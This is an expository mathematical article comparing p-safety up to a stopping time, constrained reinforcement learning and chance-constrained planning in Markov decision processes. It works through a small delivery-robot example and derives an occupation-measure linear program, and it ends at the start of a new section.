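# Safety up to a stopping time, constrained reinforcement learning and chance-constrained planning compared

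## Safety in decisions made step by step

Safe sequential decision-making is the study of how an agent, such as a robot or a fund manager, should act step by step under uncertainty when it must avoid certain outcomes. The result of each action depends partly on chance, and the agent chooses its next action from the resulting state. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) gives two typical cases: an aircraft trying to reach its destination without a collision in uncertain weather, and an investor trying to reach a level of wealth without first falling below a floor. Usually no way of acting can rule out the bad outcome, so a safety requirement has to specify how much risk is acceptable, in what unit, and over what period.

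Safety has been defined in several ways. Safety up to a stopping time bounds the probability that the agent enters a forbidden state before it finishes its task, however long the task takes. Constrained reinforcement learning usually bounds the expected total of some cost, and chance-constrained planning bounds the probability of a violation within a set number of steps. A policy can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

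Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, has no single definition of safety. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022 and found no general definition of risk in the field. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions of safety. Under one, an agent is safe if it never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe. Another requires that the agent can always get from any state it visits to any other, so that its errors are reversible. Comparing such definitions requires a common model in which each can be written as a formula.

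### The Markov decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a transition probability for each combination of state, action and next state:

$$P(x,a,y)=\mathbb{P}[X_{t+1}=y \mid X_t=x,\ A_t=a].$$

Here $X_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $A_t$ is the action the agent takes at that time. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on how the process reached the current state.

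This restriction is weaker than it looks, because whoever builds the model decides what counts as a state. If a robot's chance of stalling depends on its battery, the state can include the charge. If it matters whether the robot has already been somewhere dangerous, one extra yes-or-no variable can record that. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) discusses such a variable. Adding variables enlarges the state space, which means more computation.

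For safety, the states fall into three groups. The target set $E$ contains the states in which the task is done, the forbidden set $U$ contains the states to avoid, and the remaining states are the working states, where the agent still has decisions to make. The names vary between papers. Chatterjee and colleagues call the forbidden set the "cemetery set", while others call it the unsafe, avoid or forbidden set. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) calls the working states the "taboo set", which is easy to misread because the process may move freely there. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) calls them the "living set".

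A very small MDP is enough to show most of the differences between the requirements. It has one working state, one target state and one forbidden state. In the working state the agent can choose "fast" or "slow", every step costs 1, and the process stops as soon as it enters the target or the forbidden state. The transition probabilities from the working state are these:

| Action | To the target state | To the forbidden state | Stays in the working state |
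|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

A delivery robot, for example, might travel along a corridor with a stairwell. If it moves fast, each step has a 50% chance of ending the run, and 10% of endings are falls. If it moves slowly, each step has a 10% chance of ending the run, and 1% of endings are falls.

### Trajectories and policies

A trajectory, or history, is the sequence of alternating states and actions in one run, beginning with the starting state. In the two-action example, a trajectory might be "working, fast, working, slow, target".

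A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind is the history-dependent randomised policy, under which the agent draws its action at random with probabilities that may depend on everything that has happened so far. Under a Markov policy, the probabilities depend only on the current state and the time, and under a stationary policy, they depend only on the current state. A policy is deterministic, or pure, if it involves no random draw.

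In the two-action example, a stationary policy is a single number, the probability of choosing "fast" whenever the process is in the working state. The only two pure stationary policies are always fast and always slow.

The agent can also follow a lottery policy, drawing one of several stationary policies at random at the start and keeping to it throughout the run. For instance, it might toss a coin to choose between always fast and always slow. If it tosses only once, rather than at every step, a run never contains both actions, and the agent has to remember the result.

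A clock can replace that memory. Omidi and colleagues point out that every lottery policy has a Markov counterpart with the same probability of each state and action at each time. If the coin is fair, the agent uses "fast" with probability 0.5 at the first step. If the process is still in the working state one step later, the coin is more likely to have landed on "slow", because slow runs last longer. The weights are $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for "fast" and $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ for "slow". The Markov counterpart therefore uses "fast" with probability $0.25/0.70$, about 0.36, at the second step, and with probability about 0.24 at the third. This policy is not stationary, because its probabilities change with time even though the working state stays the same.

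Whether a stationary policy is enough depends on the problem. Chatterjee and colleagues prove, under mild technical conditions, that a deterministic stationary policy is optimal when the only objective is to maximise the probability of reaching the target before the cemetery set. If the agent must optimise one quantity under a limit on another, the best policy may have to randomise, and Omidi and colleagues construct problems in which no stationary policy comes close to the best Markov one. Much of the work on safety up to a stopping time, including Wisniewski and Bujorianu's, still uses stationary policies because they are simpler to compute and carry out.

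Once the starting state $x$ and the policy $\pi$ are fixed, the probability of a finite trajectory is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the agent takes the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. Under the policy "always fast", the trajectory "working, fast, working, fast, target" has probability $0.50\times0.45=0.225$. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends these products to a single probability law over infinite runs. $\mathbb{P}_x^\pi$ denotes probability under this law, and $\mathbb{E}_x^\pi$ denotes expectation, the average over all runs from $x$ under $\pi$.

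### Stopping times and hitting times

A task like the robot's has no fixed length. It ends when some event occurs, and the time of that event varies from run to run. Mathematicians model this end time as a stopping time, a random time $\tau$ such that, for every $t$, the history up to $t$ is enough to decide whether $\tau$ has arrived.

The instruction "stop at the first petrol station" defines a stopping time, because the driver recognises the first station on reaching it. If the driver has no map, "stop at the last petrol station before the border" defines a random time that is not a stopping time, because the driver can't tell on reaching a station whether there is another further along the road.

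The most useful stopping times are hitting times. The hitting time of a set $A$ is the first time at which the process is in $A$,

$$\tau_A=\min\{t\ge 0 : X_t\in A\},$$

with $\tau_A=\infty$ if the process never gets there. A glance at the current state settles whether the process has just entered the set, so hitting times are always stopping times. In the two-action example the run ends at $\tau=\min(\tau_E,\tau_U)$, the first arrival in the target or the forbidden state.

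In the example, the time one step before the process enters the forbidden state is not a stopping time. The process is in the working state then, as it was at every earlier step, and nothing in the history identifies this step as the last one before failure. An agent that could halt at that time would never fail. Using only stopping times keeps such foresight out of the definitions.

Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish two families of problems that end at a random time. In optimal stopping, the agent decides when to quit, as the holder of a financial option decides when to exercise it. In the other family, the task ends when a particular event occurs in the process, such as the ruin of an insurance fund or arrival at a destination. The agent's actions influence when that event occurs, but the agent cannot end the task directly. Safety up to a hitting time belongs to this second family.

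A run that ends at a random time may also never end. In the two-action example, it ends with probability one. Each step ends the run with probability at least 0.1, whatever the agent does, so the probability that it is still going after $n$ steps is at most $0.9^n$, which shrinks to zero. Yet no fixed number of steps is certain to be enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) makes the stronger assumption that every run ends within a fixed number of steps $\tau_{\max}$. The paper presents this as another way of saying "finite almost surely", but the example shows that the two conditions differ.

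### Three requirements

With this vocabulary each requirement takes one line. The first uses the two hitting times:

$$\mathbb{P}_x^\pi[\tau_U<\tau_E]\le p.$$

The probability on the left is the hitting risk, the chance that the process enters the forbidden set before the target set. The requirement that it be at most $p$ is called p-safety. P-safety grew out of stochastic control, in particular the control of random processes up to an exit time, and out of reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can reach. The name is recent, and Mazumdar and colleagues trace the notion to a 2017 conference paper by Wisniewski and Bujorianu on systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

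Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the forbidden set with a cost function $c$, which attaches a number to each state and action. The cost might measure fuel, wear, or time spent near a hazard. The requirement bounds its expected sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_x^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(X_t,A_t)\Big]\le d.$$

The end $T$ may be a fixed number, a stopping time or infinity. When $T$ is infinite, it is common to give later costs less weight. A problem with this bound and a separate reward for the agent to maximise is a constrained MDP, or CMDP. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which papers such as *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) still cite as the source of the framework. Gu and colleagues say that researchers often model safe reinforcement learning as a CMDP, and their formulation allows several costs, each with its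 own bound.

Chance-constrained planning returns to a probability, this time with a fixed horizon of $N$ steps:

$$\mathbb{P}_x^\pi[X_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\in\{0,1,\dots,N\}]\le\delta.$$

This is the joint form of the constraint, which counts a violation at any time within the horizon. The idea comes from operations research, where Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming in 1959. It allows a constraint in an optimisation problem with random data to hold with a prescribed probability rather than always. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula above in nearly the same notation and notes that researchers have studied it mainly in control theory.

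*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a bound on expected cost with a bound on the probability of leaving a safe set at any time within the horizon. With a suitably chosen cost, a policy that meets the expected-cost bound also meets the probability bound, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

The word "cost" has two meanings here. In the two-action example, each step costs 1, and the agent's objective is to keep this running cost low, which has nothing to do with danger. The cost $c$ in a CMDP's constraint is kept separate from the objective so that good performance cannot compensate for exceeding the limit.

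### Always fast and always slow

For the two pure policies, the hitting risk and the mean duration follow from a short calculation. Under always fast, the process enters the forbidden state at step $t+1$ if it stays in the working state for $t$ steps and then fails, which has probability $0.5^t\times0.05$. Adding up over all $t$ gives the hitting risk:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.5^t\times0.05=\frac{0.05}{1-0.5}=0.10.$$

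The agent takes step $t+1$ whenever the run has survived the first $t$ steps, which happens with probability $0.5^t$, so the mean duration is $1+0.5+0.25+\cdots=2$ steps. Since each step costs 1, the mean running cost is also 2.

The same sums for always slow give a hitting risk of $0.001/0.1=0.01$ and a mean duration of $1/0.1=10$.

We can check these values without infinite sums by looking one step ahead. After one step under the always-fast policy, the run has either ended or returned to where it began. The mean duration $v$ therefore satisfies $v=1+0.5v$, and the hitting risk $s$ satisfies $s=0.05+0.5s$, which again give $v=2$ and $s=0.10$. These are the simplest cases of equations that Wisniewski and Bujorianu derive for MDPs in general.

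| Policy | Chance of failure at each step | Mean duration | Hitting risk | Chance of reaching the target first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Always slow | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

"Fast" is fifty times as dangerous as "slow" per step, but only ten times as dangerous over the whole task, because the slow robot spends five times as long in the corridor. The durations also vary far more under always slow. About 35 per cent of slow runs last more than ten steps, compared with roughly one in a thousand fast runs. This will matter to anyone who judges safety over a fixed number of steps.

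Suppose the acceptable hitting risk is $p=0.05$. Always fast fails this requirement because its hitting risk is twice the acceptable level. Always slow meets it, with a fifth of the acceptable risk, but takes five times as long as always fast. An agent that used "fast" some of the time could finish sooner than always slow and still keep its hitting risk at or below 0.05, though how much sooner depends on how it mixes the two actions.

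## Bounding the risk of failure before the task ends

To find how much sooner the delivery robot can finish with a hitting risk of at most 0.05, we need to compute the hitting risk of any policy and search among policies. Wisniewski and Bujorianu set out to provide methods for both in *Safe Dynamic Programming*.

### The safety function and its equation

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the safety function $S_\pi(x)$ gives the hitting risk from each starting state $x$, so p-safety from $x$ means that $S_\pi(x)\le p$. Despite the function's name, a high value means danger. If the process may start anywhere in a set of states, *Safety of stochastic systems* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) applies the bound to the largest value of $S_\pi$ in that set. For a start drawn at random, the paper defines weak p-safety, which applies the bound to the overall probability of failure. For example, let $p = 0.05$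 and suppose a robot starts half the time from a place with risk 0 and half the time from a place with risk 0.08. Its overall risk is 0.04, so it is weakly p-safe, although the risk from the second place is above 0.05.

Some earlier definitions use a strict inequality. *Stochastic safety for Markov chains* (Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris, 2021) requires a probability less than $p$. A strict inequality can leave an optimisation problem with no best policy. If using "fast" more often always saves time, the best policy would lie exactly on the bound, but the strict inequality excludes it, and every policy that remains can be improved.

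The values of $S_\pi$ outside the working states are immediate. A process that starts in the forbidden set has already failed, so $S_\pi=1$ there, and a process that starts in the target set has already succeeded, so $S_\pi=0$ there. For a working state $x$, we look one step ahead. Averaging over the policy's choice of action gives the probability of moving from $x$ to $y$:

$$P_\pi(x,y)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,P(x,a,y).$$

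The next state is either forbidden, in which case the run has failed, or in the target set, in which case it has succeeded, or another working state $y$. In the last case the remaining risk is $S_\pi(y)$, because neither the transition probabilities nor a stationary policy depends on how the process got to $y$. Writing $H$ for the set of working states, we have

$$S_\pi(x)=\underbrace{\sum_{y\in U}P_\pi(x,y)}_{K(x)}+\sum_{y\in H}P_\pi(x,y)\,S_\pi(y).$$

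The target set contributes nothing because its value is 0. If $Q$ is the matrix of transition probabilities among the working states, and $K$ is the column of one-step probabilities of entering the forbidden set, the whole system of equations is

$$S=QS+K.$$

This is a Dirichlet problem. The classical example is finding the temperature at every point inside a body from the temperatures on its surface, where each interior value is an average of the values around it. Here the forbidden and target sets correspond to the surface, with the value 1 on the forbidden set and 0 on the target set.

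In the two-action example, $Q$ and $K$ are single numbers. If the agent chooses "fast" with probability $\alpha$ at every step, then $Q=0.9-0.4\alpha$ and $K=0.001+0.049\alpha$, so

$$S=\frac{0.001+0.049\,\alpha}{0.1+0.4\,\alpha}.$$

An even mix ($\alpha=0.5$) has a hitting risk of 0.085, much closer to the 0.10 of always choosing fast than to the 0.01 of always choosing slow.

With more working states, the solution is $S=(I-Q)^{-1}K$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse has a useful meaning. It equals the sum

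$$G=I+Q+Q^2+Q^3+\cdots,$$

and the entry of $Q^k$ in row $x$ and column $y$ is the probability that a process starting from $x$ is in $y$ after $k$ steps without having left the working states. Summed over $k$, these probabilities give the expected number of visits to $y$. So $S=GK$ means that the hitting risk is the expected number of visits to each working state, multiplied by the chance of failing on the next step, and added up. For always slow, this is 10 visits times 0.001. Wisniewski and Bujorianu call $G$ the occupation operator.

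The formula works only if the process leaves the working states with probability one. Suppose we add a working state in which the robot's wheels have jammed, so that it stays there with probability one. The equation for this state is $S=S+0$, which every number satisfies, so $I-Q$ has no inverse. The true hitting risk is 0, since a jammed robot never falls, but the equation does not determine that value. Wisniewski and Bujorianu exclude such cases by assuming that the process is transient on $H$, meaning that with probability one it visits $H$ only finitely many times. With finitely many working states, $Q^n$ then shrinks to zero and the equation has exactly one solution. Repeatedly replacing $S$ by $QS+K$ then converges to this solution from any initial guess, because each round multiplies the error by $Q$.

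### The safest policy

Before looking for the best p-safe policy, it is worth checking that there is one. The lowest achievable hitting risk $S^*$ satisfies the same equation with a minimum over actions:

$$S^*(x)=\min_a\Big[\sum_{y\in U}P(x,a,y)+\sum_{y\in H}P(x,a,y)\,S^*(y)\Big].$$

This is a Bellman equation, the basic equation of dynamic programming, which breaks a long decision problem into one-step choices. Wisniewski and Bujorianu solve it by iteration. In the two-action example, the bracket is $0.05+0.5s$ for "fast" and $0.001+0.9s$ for "slow". If we start from $s=0$, the successive minima are 0.001, 0.0019 and 0.00271, and they rise towards 0.01. The $n$-th minimum is the lowest possible probability of failing within the first $n$ steps. At the limit, "fast" gives 0.055 and "slow" gives 0.01, so the safest policy is to choose "slow" every time, and no policy is p-safe for $p$ below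 0.01.

Control theorists had already studied problems of this kind, usually by maximising the probability of success. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) covers systems whose state has both a discrete and a continuous part. Its running example is a building in which only one room can be heated at a time. The discrete part records which heater is on, the continuous part records the temperatures, and the aim is to keep every room within a given temperature range for $N$ steps.

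The probability of staying in a safe set $A$ throughout is the expected value of a product,

$$\mathbb{E}_x^\pi\Big[\prod_{k=0}^{N}\mathbf{1}_A(X_k)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 in the safe set and 0 outside it. A single visit outside makes the whole product 0. Abate and colleagues maximise this by working backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, the value of an unsafe state is 0, and the value of a safe state is the best achievable average of the next step's values. They show that minimising the probability of ever leaving the set, which they write as the expected maximum of the indicators of being outside, leads to the same policies. An earlier conference paper, Amin, Abate and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, had already treated safety verification as an optimal control problem.

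This formulation has no target set. An agent that never leaves a safe corner does perfectly, which suits a thermostat but not a delivery robot. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, added a target, and maximised the probability of reaching it within a finite horizon while avoiding the unsafe states on the way. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, write this reach-avoid probability as

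$$\mathbb{E}_x^\pi\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{N}\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{j-1}\mathbf{1}_H(X_i)\Big)\mathbf{1}_E(X_j)\Big].$$

The term for $j$ equals 1 only if the process stays in working states until it first reaches the target at step $j$. This can happen for at most one $j$, so the sum is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Chatterjee and colleagues removed the fixed horizon and let the process run until it reaches the target or the cemetery set. Their Bellman equation assigns 1 to the target and 0 to the cemetery set, and maximises the average next value at all other states. They assume the process stops under every Markov policy. Every run then ends in one of the two sets, so the highest probability of success is exactly $1-S^*$, and maximising the probability of success is the same as minimising the hitting risk.

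Other work considers the worst case instead of assuming that the transition probabilities are known. *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games* (Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues, 2011) studies the reach-avoid problem against an adversary who also influences the process. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski, 2024) defines a robust safety function for transition probabilities known only to lie within a certain distance of an estimate, and derives an upper bound on that function.

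### From the safest policy to an acceptable risk

People seldom want the safest policy, because it reduces risk no matter how much that harms other objectives. P-safety sets a threshold for risk and lets the agent pursue another objective as long as the risk stays below it.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) formulates nearly the same problem in reinforcement learning. It defines a set of error states in which the process ends, and calls the probability of ever entering an error state the risk. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to a risk of at most $\omega$. Geibel and Wysotzki trace a similar idea in planning to Fulkerson, Littman and Keim (1998), who discussed finding the minimum-cost plan subject to a constraint on the probability of reaching a goal.

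Much of the research on risk at the time concerned the variance of the reward or its worst values. Geibel and Wysotzki found that these measures can entirely fail to reflect the danger. In their test problem, a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible.

A simpler approach would be to attach a large penalty to the error states. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the penalty does not show how large the risk is. They also doubt that a chemical plant's yield and the harm from an explosion that could kill people belong in the same sum. In the two-action example, there is also no penalty that singles out a policy with a hitting risk of 0.05. With a penalty of $M$ steps for a failure, the expected total is $2+0.1M$ steps for always fast and $10+0.01M$ for always slow. Always fast has the lower total if $M$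 is below about 88.9, and always slow has the lower total above that. At the switching point, every mixture of the two has the same total.

Geibel and Wysotzki's own method also uses a weighted sum, but adjusts the weight according to the risk. It starts with the minimum-risk policy and increases the weight on the reward until the risk from some starting state exceeds $\omega$. They tested it on a six-by-six grid with 11 error states along two edges and two goals, one of them close to the error states. Each move had a 21 per cent chance of going in a wrong direction. With $\omega=0.13$, the minimum-risk policy kept all 25 other states below the threshold and had an average value (the discounted reward for reaching a goal) of 0.442. The policy that ignored risk had a value of 0.46 but left two states above the threshold. The method found a policy between these two that kept all 25 states within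 the threshold.

Geibel and Wysotzki restrict their method to deterministic stationary policies for efficiency and predictability, though they acknowledge that the best policy under a constraint generally has to randomise. In the two-action example, the only deterministic stationary policy that meets the bound is always slow, so the restriction raises the mean duration to ten steps. Their learning algorithm also estimates risk from experience, and *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that this requires repeated visits to the error states.

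### The occupation measure

To search over randomised policies, it helps to use the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state as the unknowns, because the hitting risk is linear in these numbers. It is not linear in the action probabilities. In the formula for the two-action example, $\alpha$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

These expected numbers form the occupation measure. With $\tau=\min(\tau_E,\tau_U)$, it is

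$$\gamma(x,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{P}^\pi[X_t=x,\ A_t=a,\ t<\tau].$$

The condition $t<\tau$ ends the count when the process stops. Some definitions of the occupation measure omit it. *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (2026), which concerns probabilistic computer programs, counts visits over the whole infinite run and notes that more general definitions include a stopping time.

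The condition also simplifies a step that Wisniewski and Bujorianu treat as an obstacle. They say that, because $\tau$ is random, one cannot move the expectation inside a sum that ends at $\tau$. That is true of the sum as they write it. But a sum up to $\tau$ is the same as an infinite sum in which every term from $\tau$ onwards is zero, and for non-negative costs one can take the expectation of that sum term by term. If $\ell(x,a)$ is the running cost, the expected total cost is therefore

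$$\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a \gamma(x,a)\,\ell(x,a).$$

An arbitrary collection of non-negative numbers will not do as an occupation measure, because the agent can't visit a state more often than the process enters it. The exact condition comes from following the process through one run. The indicator of being in state $y$ at the end equals the indicator of being there at the start, plus all the changes along the way:

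$$\mathbf{1}[X_\tau=y]=\mathbf{1}[X_0=y]+\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\big(\mathbf{1}[X_{t+1}=y]-\mathbf{1}[X_t=y]\big).$$

Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability of starting in $y$ and $\lambda(y)$ the probability of stopping there. Taking expectations gives

$$\lambda(y)=\mu(y)+\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\gamma(x,a)\,P(x,a,y)-\sum_a\gamma(y,a),$$

where the last sum is zero if $y$ is not a working state. This is the balance equation, which Wisniewski and Bujorianu call the evolution equation. It ties the occupation measure to the stopping distribution.

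For a working state, $\lambda(y)=0$, because the process never stops there. The expected number of visits to $y$ then equals the probability of starting in $y$ plus the expected number of arrivals from working states. For a forbidden state, there are no visits before the process stops, so $\lambda(y)$ is just the expected number of arrivals. Let $\kappa(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ leads straight into the forbidden set. Adding up $\lambda(y)$ over the forbidden states, for a process that starts in a working state, gives the hitting risk:

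$$\mathbb{P}^\pi[\tau_U<\tau_E]=\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\gamma(x,a)\,\kappa(x,a).$$

### The linear program for the best p-safe policy

Cost, balance and risk are now all linear in $\gamma$, so the search for the best p-safe policy becomes a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Mazumdar and colleagues state it in their 2024 paper as the maximisation of a reward. In terms of a running cost, it is

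$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\gamma(x,a)\,\ell(x,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \gamma(x,a)\ge 0 &&\text{for all } x\in H \text{ and all } a,\\
& \sum_a\gamma(y,a)=\mu(y)+\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\gamma(x,a)\,P(x,a,y) &&\text{for all } y\in H,\\
& \sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\gamma(x,a)\,\kappa(x,a)\le p.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint requires each expected number of uses to be nonnegative. The second contains one balance equation for each working state and makes $\gamma$ consistent with the starting distribution and the transition probabilities. Without it, the optimal solution would be never to act. The third requires p-safety for the given starting distribution, which is a different problem from requiring p-safety from every working state. If the process starts from a single state $x_0$, then $\mu$ is 1 at $x_0$ and 0 elsewhere.

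The solution gives a stationary policy by taking proportions:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\gamma(x,a)}{\sum_{b}\gamma(x,b)}.$$

If the process never visits some state, the denominator there is zero and any action will do.

When there are finitely many states and actions and every policy eventually leaves the working states with probability one, this policy is optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole history. The derivation of the balance equation did not assume a stationary policy, so the occupation measure of any p-safe policy satisfies the constraints. Conversely, the stationary policy obtained from a solution $\gamma$ has $\gamma$ as its occupation measure, because under transience the balance equations have only one solution for a given stationary policy. If the process could stay in the working states forever, a solution might put weight on loops that no run enters, and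 this argument would fail.

There is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state. Each working state adds one equation to the program and the risk bound adds another constraint, so an optimal corner of the feasible region has at most one more positive entry than there are visited states. Each visited state has at least one positive entry, so at most one state can have two. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a similar result by Feinberg and Shwartz for constrained problems in which both criteria have the same discount factor.

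In the two-action example, the program has two unknowns, the expected uses $\gamma_f$ of "fast" and $\gamma_s$ of "slow". Every step costs 1, so with $p=0.05$ the problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \gamma_f+\gamma_s\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \gamma_f,\gamma_s\ge 0,\\
& \gamma_f+\gamma_s=1+0.5\,\gamma_f+0.9\,\gamma_s,\\
& 0.05\,\gamma_f+0.001\,\gamma_s\le 0.05.
\end{aligned}
$$

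The balance equation simplifies to $0.5\gamma_f+0.1\gamma_s=1$, or $\gamma_s=10-5\gamma_f$. The mean duration is therefore $10-4\gamma_f$, which means that the agent should use "fast" as much as the risk bound allows. Substituting for $\gamma_s$ in the bound gives $0.045\gamma_f\le0.04$, so

$$\gamma_f=\tfrac{8}{9},\qquad \gamma_s=\tfrac{50}{9},\qquad \gamma_f+\gamma_s=\tfrac{58}{9}\approx 6.44.$$

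The agent chooses "fast" with probability $\tfrac{8/9}{58/9}=\tfrac{4}{29}$, or about 0.14, at every step.

| Policy | Expected uses of "fast" | Expected uses of "slow" | Mean duration | Hitting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| "Fast" with probability 4/29 | 0.89 | 5.56 | 6.44 | 0.05 |
| "Fast" with probability 1/2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0.085 |
| Always fast | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |

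The robot saves about 3.6 steps by using all the permitted risk. Fast steps make up only 14 per cent of all steps but account for about 89 per cent of the risk. Between $p=0.01$ and $p=0.10$, each extra percentage point of permitted risk shortens the task by $8/9$ of a step on average.

A lottery policy can achieve the same averages. The agent draws once at the start, and then always uses "fast" with probability $4/9$ or always uses "slow" with probability $5/9$. On average, it also uses "fast" $8/9$ times and "slow" $50/9$ times. The two policies therefore have the same occupation measure, and so the same mean duration and hitting risk.

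The program has only one occupation measure because Mazumdar and colleagues stop the process when it first enters either the target or the forbidden set. They contrast this with the journal article *Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Markov Decision Processes* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2023), which lets the process leave the forbidden set and still reach the target. That article needs two occupation measures because costs continue after a failure, while the risk depends only on what happens up to the first entry.

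Safe reinforcement learning often uses linear programs, but usually for discounted sums. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts algorithms for discounted rewards and costs with the algorithm by Mazumdar and colleagues, which defines safety by an undiscounted reach-avoid property.

### A check that uses only one-step probabilities

The risk constraint in the linear program links all the states, since a visit to any of them uses up part of the same risk allowance. Wisniewski and Bujorianu worry that such global methods may be prohibitive for large state spaces, and propose a requirement that can be checked one state at a time.

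Let $L(x)$ be the probability of entering the target set in one step from $x$, just as $K(x)$ is the probability of entering the forbidden set in one step. A policy is q-relatively safe if

$$K(x)\le q\,L(x)\quad\text{for every working state } x.$$

For $q=1/19$, for example, the chance of succeeding on the next step must be at least 19 times the chance of failing, wherever the process is. Wisniewski and Bujorianu use a strict inequality in their definition and a weak one in their algorithm. The weak one must be correct, because a state from which the process can enter neither set in one step has $K=L=0$ and would fail the strict version.

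The connection with p-safety is short. The entries of $G$ are expected numbers of visits, so they can't be negative, and multiplying both sides by $G$ preserves the inequality. The left side becomes the hitting risk $S=GK$, and the right side becomes $qT$, where $T=GL$ is the probability of reaching the target first. Under transience $S+T=1$, so

$$S\le q(1-S),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad S\le\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

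With $q=p/(1-p)$, the right-hand side is exactly $p$. A q-relatively safe policy is therefore p-safe from every working state.

Lemma 5 of *Safe Dynamic Programming* states the converse, that a Markov chain is p-safe *only if* it is q-relatively safe with $q=p/(1-p)$, which would make the local check necessary. Its proof instead shows that the check is sufficient: $S\le p$ is equivalent to $S\le qT$, and q-relative safety implies $S\le qT$. Proving the lemma as stated would require deriving $K\le qL$ from $S\le qT$. Multiplication by $G$ can't be reversed in this way, because a bad ratio in one state may be offset by a good one in another.

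The stated lemma is false for a chain with two working states, $a$ and $b$, and no choice of action. From $a$, the process enters the forbidden set with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves to $b$. From $b$, it always moves to the target. The hitting risk is 0.3 from $a$ and 0 from $b$, so the chain is p-safe for $p=0.3$. But $K(a)=0.3$ and $L(a)=0$, so the inequality $0.3\le q\cdot0$ fails for every $q$, including the lemma's value of $3/7$.

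The same thing will happen in many ordinary problems. Suppose the delivery robot's corridor has several positions and the stairwell is near the middle. If there is any chance of falling from a position two steps from the target, even one in a million, that position fails the check, and raising $q$ does not help. The requirement works best when the process can enter the forbidden set only from places where it can also enter the target.

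It is exact when all exits are from a single state. The hitting risk is then the expected number of visits to that state times $K$, and the probability of success is the same number times $L$, so their ratio is $K/L$. The two-action example has a single exit state, and the check with $q=1/19$ allows "fast" with probability up to $4/29$, the same limit as the linear program. Wisniewski and Bujorianu's illustration, a chain with three working states, also has only one that leads out. With $q=2$, they obtain a hitting risk of at most $2/3$.

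The stricter requirement simplifies optimisation because it limits the action probabilities in each state separately. The lowest-cost q-relatively safe policy therefore satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, with the minimum in each state taken over the permitted mixtures of actions. If a q-relatively safe policy exists, the resulting policy is p-safe, though its cost may be higher than that of the best p-safe policy.

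Barrier certificates, which Bujorianu and colleagues list among the ways of computing p-safety, offer a less restrictive check. In this setting, a certificate can be any non-negative function $B$ on the working states that satisfies

$$B(x)\ge K(x)+\sum_{y\in H}P_\pi(x,y)\,B(y).$$

Repeatedly substituting the inequality into itself gives $B\ge K+QK+Q^2K+\cdots=S$, so $B$ is an upper bound on the hitting risk. Each inequality involves only one state and the states that can follow it. For the two-state chain, $B(a)=0.3$ and $B(b)=0$ satisfy the inequalities. However, someone has to find a suitable $B$ first, and the smallest one is the safety function itself.

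## Bounding an expected sum of costs

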